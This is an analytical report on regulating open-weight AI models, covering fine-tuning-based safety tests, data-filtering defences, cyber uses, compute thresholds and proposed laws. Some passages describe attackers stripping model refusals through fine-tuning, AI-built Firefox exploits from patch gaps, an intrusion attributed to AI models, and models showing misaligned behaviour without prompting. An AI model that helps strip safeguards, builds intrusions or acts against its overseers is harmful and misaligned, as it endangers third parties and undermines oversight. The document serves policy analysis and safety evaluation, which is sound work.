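In 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety testing. It fine-tuned the model, as an attacker might, to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, then compared the result with its own closed model o3 and with existing open-weight models. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3. In biology it did slightly better than some of the open-weight models, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially extend what those models could do, and published the weights.

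This is a much better way to test an open-weight model than leaving its safeguards in place. OpenAI assumed that the safeguards would fail and examined what people could then do with the model. The comparison with other open models also addresses marginal risk directly. The comparison with o3 is less helpful, because ordinary users could reach o3 only through a monitored service.

The test still has limits. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI chose the tasks, did the fine-tuning and decided whether the result was acceptable, all without external oversight. They also call its standard "a moving target", because each new open model raises the level that the next one has to exceed. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. The result also applies only to gpt-oss as attackers could modify it in 2025, so it does not show that a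 model like GLM-5.3, a year later, adds equally little risk.

### Defences that might survive publication

Refusal training teaches a model not to use certain knowledge, but that knowledge stays in the weights. A more durable approach is to prevent the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach with biology, and Kim (2026) summarises the experiment in *The Open-Weight Problem*.

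The team removed documents related to biological risks from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models did little better than guessing on tests of dangerous biological knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team then tried to undo the protection by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of the kind of material it had removed. Even after that, the models scored well below one trained without filtering.

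This is the most encouraging result on open-weight safeguards so far, because the protection survived an attack that defeats ordinary refusals. An attacker has to find the missing material and pay for a lot of training to undo the protection.

The weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous documents if a user supplies them or connects it to a search tool that finds them. No defence the team tested held up against an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. A person who already has the documents gains less from the model, but it may still help by explaining a difficult paper and answering follow-up questions.

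Filtering may also work less well on larger models, which could piece together hazardous facts from harmless ones. K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment. Filtering would probably be harder for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack a program overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write or repair one. A developer that removed this knowledge might end up with a model that is poor at programming.

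Modular training is a possible way around this problem. It aims to confine a hazardous ability to its own part of the weights, which the developer can then leave out of the public version while keeping the full model for approved users. AE Studio, a technology company, and Anthropic worked on such methods in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described them as promising in July but gave no figures. Before relying on modular training, a regulator would want to know how much of the ability remains after the developer removes the module, how easily fine-tuning can restore it, and what else the model loses.

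Kim describes a different experiment, on models that misbehave without anyone asking them to. Researchers added documents about well-behaved AI to the training data, and the rate of misaligned behaviour in their tests fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Adding such documents might help a hospital that runs a model on its own servers, but it is unlikely to stop a person who deliberately trains the model to do harm.

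### What defenders gain

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model is Hugging Face's response to an intrusion in July 2026, which the company describes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Software that uses language models to sort security alerts helped Hugging Face notice the attack.

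Hugging Face staff turned to a self-hosted GLM-5.2 after commercial models blocked their analysis of the attack. Running it privately also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have a capable self-hosted model ready before an attack.

This is good evidence that an open-weight model can be useful in an emergency. But it is only one case, Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and the company made its own estimate of how much time GLM-5.2 saved. The case also doesn't show that open weights were the only solution, since a supplier of hosted models could approve security teams in advance and relax its filters for them. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

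Anthropic has tried approved access on a large scale through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders a closed model, Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Much of the benefit to defenders can therefore come from closed models. But the supplier decides who counts as a defender, and it may leave out small companies or volunteers who maintain free software, who could use an open-weight model without its approval.

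Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But CAISI found it far behind at building attacks, with a score of about 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai reported a similar pattern for GLM-5.3, which slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them.

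If open models are relatively better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, releasing these models may favour defenders somewhat. This conclusion is tentative because attackers need to find flaws too, and the scores for building attacks are rising fast.

Very little of this carries over to biology. A software company can often fix a flaw within days and send the fix to every user. Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute. He presents this as a concern that needs testing, and the tests of open models have not settled it.

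### From ability to real harm

Epoch AI ran a test unusually close to a real attack. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who do not have the update yet. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks this way for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

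The software, the flaws and the delay were all real, but nobody attacked an actual user, and the test did not establish what GLM-5.3 added to what attackers could already do. Skilled attackers have long studied repairs for the same purpose, though they usually need more time and are expensive to hire. Faster updates would protect users whether or not attackers use AI, so they are an obvious alternative to compare with restricting the model.

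No study has shown that publishing a model's weights raised the number of successful cyberattacks, and none has linked an open-weight model to a mass-casualty weapon. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. They are right about rare disasters, because even if open models carried a 5% chance of a catastrophe each year, there would be a 90% chance (0.95²) of two years without one.

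For common crimes such as fraud and ransomware, the lack of evidence is more surprising, since there are plenty of incidents to study. But it is hard to find out which model the criminals used, and a self-hosted model sends no records to its developer. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the July intrusion, the most striking AI-driven intrusion of the year, but when it published its account it still could not tell whether the attack used an open or a closed model. The attack had used closed models from OpenAI, so it was not a case of open-weight misuse.

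Downloads are easier to count, but they are weak evidence of harm because they don't show what anyone did with the files. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as R1 had, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. This suggests that the most capable model is not always the most widely downloaded.

A legislator would learn more from a trial with people. Researchers could give one group of volunteers the new open-weight model, a second group the best existing models and a third group only a search engine, then have all three attempt the same safe stand-in for a dangerous task. The differences between the groups would measure uplift, the extra ability people get from a model, and comparing the first two would show how much the new model adds to what existing models already provide. The methods are not yet standard, but NIST has published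 draft guidance on evaluating uplift and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

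## How a law states which models it covers

A developer needs to know whether a law will cover its next model, ideally before it pays for the training. A website hosting the weights and a hospital building on them need to know too. None of them can tell from a phrase like "capable of catastrophic harm", so legislators use criteria that are easier to check, such as training computation, test results, the developer's size, the number of users, the country of origin, and whether an authority has listed the model.

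According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider how early a developer could tell whether it was covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether anyone outside the company could verify the answer. It also matters how easily a developer could avoid a criterion for coverage and how fast technical progress will make that criterion obsolete.

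### Estimating training compute

Most laws on frontier models start with a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act, which is in force, sets it at 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, also in force, sets it at 10²⁶, as will New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft, is close in scope to the state laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan.

A simple formula gives a good estimate of the operations used to train a language model:

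*C* = 6*ND*

Here *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. When the model makes its prediction, each weight requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the weight takes about four more, which gives the 6.

Many recent models send each token through only a small part of the network, a design called a mixture of experts. For these models *N* is the number of active weights, which can be far below the total. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives the model a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active, and 15.5 trillion training tokens:

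6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024, uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

DeepSeek published the same figures for its two 2026 models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated compute | EU line (10²⁵) | SB 53 line (10²⁶) |
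|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Just below | Below |

V4-Pro is much more capable than Llama 3.1, yet the older model is over the EU line and V4-Pro, on this estimate, is not.

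V4-Pro is too close to the threshold for the formula to settle whether the Act's stricter duties apply, and two honest engineers could reach different answers. Another 3 × 10²³ operations, about 3% of the total, would take it over, and the estimate leaves out everything DeepSeek did after the main training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count fine-tuning and the generation of private training data, but accept estimates that are wrong by up to 30%. They also let a developer leave out the training of any "parent" models whose abilities it distils into the final one. DeepSeek says it made V4-Pro partly this way, by training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one.

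Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights, according to its model card. It would reach the EU threshold if trained on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what K2 used, so it is probably above that threshold. Reaching SB 53's threshold would take about 160 trillion tokens, so K3, the open-weight model that alarmed American officials in July, was probably outside the only American frontier law in force.

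Compute is useful for early warning because a developer has to budget for a large training run months ahead. It is harder for outsiders to verify. Anyone can count the weights in a published file, but outsiders have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

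### The EU's presumption and its list of criteria

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Under the first route, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The two weeks start when the developer knows that the model will pass this threshold, so the deadline can fall before training ends. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, and it loses the exemptions for open-source models. For models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, developers have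 until August 2027 to comply.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The Commission treats this as a moving standard. That makes sense for a law about the frontier, but it works poorly for open-weight models because they usually trail closed ones by some months. Moonshot could argue, perhaps correctly, that K3 was never among the most advanced models, but that would not change K3's ability to break into a small company's network.

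The second route, designation, can bring in a model below the line. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*:

- the number of weights;
- the quality or size of the training data;
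- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

Designation is the hardest criterion to evade, because a developer can't design a model to fall just outside a judgement that officials haven't made yet. For the same reason, nobody can be sure in advance whether a model will be covered. Checking afterwards is easy, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models.

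Late designation is a serious problem for open-weight models. Officials can't count a model's users until after release, and they may not see independent test results until then either. Designating a model after release still puts duties on the developer, but no one can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### What training compute misses

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a compute threshold, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or have the finished model use more compute when it answers. The Commission's counting rules cover much of the first three, because a developer that starts from existing weights must count the compute used to train them. The rules do little about run-time compute and leave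 a large gap for distillation.

Suppose the developer of Larch-2 first trains a private teacher model with 200 billion active weights on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer then uses the teacher to generate a trillion tokens of training text. This takes only the two prediction operations per weight for each token, or 4 × 10²³ in total. Larch-2, which has 30 billion active weights, is then trained on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's text, which takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The total that counts for Larch-2 is 2.2 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the EU line, because the teacher's own training doesn't count.

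New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature removed this clause in the 2026 amendments. California's SB 53 has no such clause either. An outsider would have struggled to apply one, because a published model doesn't come with a record of which models' answers it was trained on.

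A threshold fixed in a statute is also unlikely to stay accurate for long, because training methods improve. According to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site, K3's methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as those Moonshot used for K2 a year earlier. If that rate continued, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 4 × 10²⁵ next year and 6.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below even the EU threshold. This is one company's account of its own progress, and the rate could easily change.

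Cheaper chips create the opposite problem, as more ordinary models cross the compute threshold every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶. That would exempt ordinary models, but it would also exempt Llama 3.1 and probably K3, so no single threshold can correct both errors.

The last gap is reasoning at run time. DeepSeek's V4 models can answer directly or reason at length first, and DeepSeek published results for each setting. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, V4-Pro scored 27.4% at its middle setting. V4-Flash, which took about a quarter of the training compute, scored 33.0% at its highest. A user with enough time and hardware can therefore make up for some of the difference in training compute.

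Extended reasoning is a weaker substitute for training compute in some abilities, such as factual recall. On a test of factual recall, V4-Flash scored 34.1% at its highest reasoning setting, while V4-Pro scored 45.0% without extended reasoning. Training compute may therefore be a better guide to dangers that depend on obscure knowledge than to those that depend on solving problems step by step.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the two kinds of compute together, as a weighted sum of their logarithms:

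score = *a* log(training compute) + *b* log(run-time compute)

This could work for a hosted model, because the developer controls how long it reasons. Each user of an open-weight model makes that choice after release, so a regulator would have to assume a figure, perhaps the amount of reasoning a well-funded criminal group could afford.

### What capability tests miss

A law could instead cover models that show a dangerous ability in testing, since that ability is what legislators care about. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all "sufficiently capable" models, with an exemption for less capable ones from start-ups and universities. But "sufficiently capable" is hard to define in a rule.

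A model's test score depends heavily on how much effort the tester allows. With the same weights, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 0.4% on Apex when it answered directly and 38.3% at its highest effort setting. If a law covered every model that scored above 20%, DeepSeek could truthfully report a score above or below the threshold. A workable rule would have to require testing at the highest setting and specify the tools available and the number of attempts.

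A score also describes only the version that someone tested. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters further trained Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for legal and tax work. The model's score on a test of legal tasks rose from 70.6% to 85.7%, and its average over a wide range of tests rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, though it got slightly worse at programming. The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The team estimates that this made up for up to seven months of progress by the leading AI companies.

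That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the project cost about $40 million and most of the gains came in the fields the company had chosen. Still, a group with money and expertise could plausibly do the same for hacking. Testers of an open-weight model should therefore make a serious attempt to improve the dangerous ability by fine-tuning, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

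Capability tests give little early warning because a model can't be tested before it exists. They can also be easy to game if the developer runs them. But they can stay relevant for much longer than a compute threshold. A rule about models that can take over a corporate network unaided would still make sense in ten years, regardless of how much it cost to train one by then.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

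Anyone who downloads open weights can change them, so a law has to specify who is responsible for the modified model. Under the AI Act, the person who modifies a model can become its "provider", the Act's term for the party with the developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines say this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their rule of thumb is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

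A hospital that fine-tuned Kimi K2 would pass this line at about 10²⁴ operations. Training on 100 million tokens of medical notes would take 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is some 50,000 times fewer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the rule is meant to exclude most fine-tuning. This is good for hospitals, and it would be hard to justify giving every small firm that adapts a model the same paperwork as a large developer.

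Thomson Reuters is a harder case. The Commission allows an estimate from hardware, made by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed per chip and the share of that speed actually used. If all 368 of the company's Nvidia B200 chips ran for three weeks, each at a third of its peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run took about 5 × 10²³ operations.

Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active weights, so Thomson Reuters's run would exceed a third of the original training compute only if Alibaba had trained the model on less than about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than twice that many, so Thomson Reuters is probably below the threshold. But if a company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations,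 or about 3.3 × 10²², and the run used some 15 times that. Whether Thomson Reuters counts as a provider could thus depend on what it can find out about Alibaba's training run.

Someone who becomes the provider of an ordinary model by modifying it has to document only the changes and the data used for them. If the model is a systemic-risk model, they take on the full set of duties for such models.

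The larger problem is that the one-third rule depends on how much compute a modification uses, and the most worrying modification, removing a model's refusals, needs only a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could argue under its broader test that this significantly changes the systemic risk, but an anonymous uploader is unlikely to consult it. The rule also doesn't add up successive modifications, so three companies could each add a quarter of the original compute, one after another, without any of them becoming a provider.

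American legislators have tried a fixed compute threshold instead. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis describes a version of the vetoed bill that would have covered a fine-tuned copy of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 counts the compute from a developer's own fine-tuning together with that of the original run. However, it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's model is probably not one.

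### Revenue, users and country of origin

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act put their heaviest duties, including the published safety plan, on frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to spare universities and start-ups. SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large group can't avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

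A revenue test suits open weights poorly, because a company may earn very little from a model it gives away. A laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales would avoid the heaviest duties. Outsiders can look up a listed company's revenue but often not a private company's. California's legislators acknowledged part of the problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

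The number of users works even less well as a criterion. A company that runs a hosted service knows how many accounts it has, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home never registers with anyone. The threshold of 10,000 business users in Annex XIII would therefore cover a popular hosted service long before it covered an equally popular downloadable model. Download counts are public, but they don't measure users, because one engineer can download a model 50 times, or once for an entire hospital.

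Representative Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act, which is not law, would use a model's country of origin as a criterion for federal systems. Origin is usually easy to establish when a developer first publishes a model, but much less clear after the model is modified. Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company, developed its model with Imperial College London from Chinese starting weights. A rule that covered the modified model would restrict a model that may behave very differently from the original. Chen and colleagues report, for instance, that its score on a test of political neutrality rose from 51.5% to 97.3%. But exempting modified models would encourage people to fine-tune a Chinese model slightly and call it Canadian to avoid the restriction.

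A model's origin is relevant to the concern about sabotaged code, but it is a weak guide to whether the model could help with a biological weapon.

### Combining the criteria

| Criterion | Legal status | Can an outsider tell in advance? | How easy is it to evade? | How fast does it date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | In force in the EU and California; New York from January 2027 | Roughly, if the developer publishes its figures | Fairly easy, through distillation | Within a few years |
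| Tested capability | In force in the EU, mainly through the compute presumption | No, only after testing | Easy if the developer chooses the settings | Slowly, if the rule names a specific ability |
| Revenue | In force in California; New York from January 2027 | Often not, for private companies | Hard for large groups | Slowly |
| Number of users | In force in the EU, as a factor in designation | No | Self-hosted use escapes the count | Slowly |
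| Country of origin | Proposed for AI models in federal systems; not law | Usually, unless someone has modified the model | Easy, by fine-tuning and renaming | Slowly |
| Designation | In force in the EU | No, only once the model is on the list | Hard | Slowly, if officials keep up |

Ansari concludes that compute is useful for a first screening but not enough for a complete system. This seems right, and it makes the way a law combines its criteria especially important. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so each added criterion reduces the number of developers covered. In the EU, a model can qualify through either compute or designation, so the law can cover more models than it would with compute alone. For example, V4-Pro is far below California's compute threshold, so DeepSeek's revenue is irrelevant there. In the EU,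 the Commission could designate the model without settling whether its training used slightly more or less than 10²⁵ operations.

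## Whether open and closed models are treated alike

Once a law covers a model, the developer's duties may still depend on whether it publishes the weights. The EU's AI Act excuses some open-source developers from paperwork, and an American export rule from January 2025 controlled certain closed weights but not published ones. California applies the same text to open and closed models, as do several American bills. Some duties in those bills, such as shutting a model down, seem to assume that the developer controls every copy. If a developer can obey such a law only by keeping its weights private, the law in effect bans publishing them.

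### Exemptions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has three main exemptions for open-source AI, and all are in force. One, Article 2(12), covers AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. A volunteer who publishes a free program for sorting holiday photographs, for example, has no duties under the Act. The exemption does not apply to high-risk systems (such as programs that screen job applicants), prohibited practices, or systems with transparency duties (such as chatbots and deepfake generators).

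Articles 53(2) and 54(6) cover general-purpose models, so they matter more to companies like DeepSeek. The developer of such a model normally has to:

- write technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from writing the documentation and informing other companies. Article 54(6) lets those outside the EU offer their models there without appointing an EU representative. In the Act's preamble, the legislators reason that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. Publication reveals little about the training data, however, so open-source developers keep the copyright and summary duties. The exemption is sensibly drafted because it mainly removes duties that publication partly fulfils.

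To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires large users to get separate permission. It may require users to credit the developer and set reasonable limits on dangerous uses.

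Llama 3.1 and K3, two well-known open-weight models, would fail. Llama 3.1's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and K3's requires larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. R1 should pass because its licence has no such terms.

Under the guidelines, a model also doesn't qualify if its developer charges for access or, in most cases, collects users' personal data in return for access. The developer may sell optional support as long as people can use the model for free without it.

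The exemptions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) do not apply to models with systemic risk, so their developers have the same duties as developers of equally powerful closed models. K3 is probably above the compute threshold for systemic risk, so a more generous licence would not have qualified Moonshot for the exemptions.

Some of those duties make little sense for published weights. For example, the developer of a systemic-risk model must protect it from theft, but nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download for free. The EU's voluntary code of practice therefore ends the security measures once the developer publishes the weights. It also exempts any closed model from these measures if it is less capable than one the public can already download.

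The exemptions save a large company a little paperwork, but they help a university group without lawyers much more. The EU treats open developers of powerful models like everyone else and favours those whose models are fairly weak, which is where a mistake would do the least damage.

### The American rule that controlled only closed weights

In January 2025, shortly before the Biden administration ended, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) added entry ECCN 4E091 to the US list of controlled technologies. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a licence or a licence exception to send those weights abroad.

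BIS excluded all published weights. It wrote that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left room for a different conclusion later.

BIS also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. It argued that a hostile government would have no reason to steal or smuggle a weaker model when it could download a better one. This is the idea of marginal risk applied to exports, and it is convincing but limited.

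The exclusion would have grown as open models improved. If an American company had finished a closed model in January and someone had published a better open-weight model in August, the company could have exported the closed model's weights freely from August. By most estimates, open models trail closed ones by three to ten months, so the rule would probably have controlled each closed model for less than a year. The open-weight model could have come from any country, so DeepSeek could have lifted the export control on an American model by publishing a stronger one.

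Officials would have needed a way to decide which of two models was less powerful, and the answer can depend on the test. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 in one of CAISI's tests and fell far behind it in another. An exporter could have chosen the test that suited its case.

A separate exclusion let people adapt published models without bringing the new model under the rule, as long as they added no more than 10²⁵ operations of training, or 10% of the original amount if that was higher. For Llama 3.1 405B, 10% would have been 3.8 × 10²⁴, so the limit was 10²⁵. That is about a quarter of the computation Meta had used, and far more than almost any ordinary fine-tuning uses.

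Under the rule, a developer could need a licence to send its weights to one trusted customer abroad, but not to post them online for everyone, including the Chinese army. This was an awkward result, though BIS could reply that a licence is useful only while somebody still controls the file. That explains why BIS did not try to control weights that were already public, but it is a weaker reason for letting a developer publish new ones.

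BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, it told its officials not to enforce the rule and announced that it would rescind it.

### One text for both in California

SB 53, which is in force, neither exempts open-weight models nor imposes special duties on them. Its definition of deployment includes letting other people copy or modify a model, so uploading weights counts as deployment, as does opening a hosted service.

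California requires developers to publish a report before releasing a frontier model or a modified version of one, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The report must cover the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments. An open developer can meet these requirements as easily as a closed one. Large developers must also explain how they secure their weights, but legislators limited this to "unreleased" weights, so companies remain free to release them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

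California's incident-reporting rule has the same wording for open and closed models, but it is easier on open developers. A developer must report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Anthropic can find misuse of its hosted models in its own logs, whereas a developer that publishes weights may first learn of an incident from the news. California will therefore probably receive fewer reports about open-weight models, even if they cause as many incidents as closed ones.

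SB 53 works for both open and closed models partly because it does not set a maximum level of risk. A large developer must write and follow its own safety plan. It can truthfully state in the plan that it will be unable to monitor a model after publication, and still publish the weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses much the same approach. The conflict becomes serious only when a law requires the developer to achieve a result, such as stopping a model or keeping its risk below a limit.

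### Would the AI Kill Switch Act ban open weights?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The bill has not become law.

A developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so the bill's shutdown duty looks at first like a ban on publishing powerful models. The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives text make this much less clear. The bill covers a company only if it does all of the following:

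- operates the model, or a product that contains it;
- offers it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism;
- earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates' revenue.

The computing power used to develop the model must also have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

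A company that only publishes weights would probably fall outside the definition. It could argue that a download page is not similar to a hosted service, because the person who downloads the file runs the model. It would also struggle to earn $500 million from weights it gives away.

| Company | Covered by the bill? | Could it obey a shutdown order? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to a closed model and earns $600 million from it | Yes | Yes |
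| Only publishes weights | Probably not | No, but it would not receive one |
| Publishes weights, also hosts the model and earns $600 million from it | Yes | On its own servers, but not for downloaded copies |
| Cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model and earns $600 million from it | Yes | On its own servers |
| University that runs a model for research | No | Not applicable |

The bill mainly causes a problem for companies that both publish and host a model, as Moonshot and DeepSeek do. It would require them to maintain the capability to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". A company can comply if that phrase means the service it runs, but if the phrase includes every copy of the weights, the company broke the rule by publishing them and can never fix this.

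The penalties are large enough that companies would have to take the broader reading seriously. A violation could cost $2 million a day, or $730 million a year, which is more than the minimum revenue that brings a company under the bill. Disobeying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Companies get 30 days to correct a technical defect without penalty, but they can't recall a published file in that time.

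The narrower reading seems better, because a duty to maintain control over strangers' computers would be absurd, and judges usually avoid absurd readings when the words allow another. The sponsors also seem to have had closed models in mind. Lieu said in August that the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, considering, among other factors, how developers make the weights available. The sponsors do not say whether publication should count for or against coverage. A future Secretary could therefore add companies that only publish weights, giving them a duty they could not perform.

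The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 solved this problem by limiting the shutdown duty to models and modified copies that the developer controlled. The same limit would fit easily into the federal bill. Private copies would have no kill switch, as would be the case under any wording.

The bill also errs in the opposite direction, because it would not require a company that only publishes weights to report an incident it learned about, although the company could do so. A better text would separate reporting, which any developer can do, from shutting down a particular copy, which only its operator can do.

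### The SAFE AI Act and liability for other people's versions

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced an outline in November and had a discussion draft by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Act as the strongest of three federal proposals, none of which is law. The other two are the revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

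Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Most measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

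The claim that this draft would end open-weight releases overstates what these provisions do. Hashim and colleagues describe no ban on publishing weights, and the November statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs and her co-sponsors does not mention open models. Testing before deployment suits open-weight models particularly well because the developer still has the only copy at that point. A power to block a dangerous release would stop some models, but developers could still release those that passed.

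The safety standards could have a much broader effect, depending on what the government put in them. A standard that required developers to monitor every user would rule out all open-weight releases, whereas one based on how much help a model gives with a biological weapon, even after fine-tuning, would allow many of them.

Liability is the better argument for the claim. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a model with a hidden flaw, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of an accident that does $1 million of damage to somebody else. On average, that means 10 accidents and $10 million of damage a year. A company that hosts the model can investigate the first accident and correct the flaw for everybody, so it might pay for only one or two accidents. An open developer can publish a corrected version, but if half the organisations never install it, the old version will still cause about five accidents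 a year, and the developer would owe $5 million a year for a product that brings in no money.

A cautious board might well stop publishing. The result depends on details such as whether damages are capped, whether a developer can avoid liability by issuing a correction, and above all who is liable for a modified copy. If a hospital fine-tunes the model and gives it permission to delete records, the original developer may have little to do with a deletion. If a gang removes the safeguards and tells the model to attack a bank, the gang intended the attack but the developer did not, so the attack could count as either intended or "unintended".

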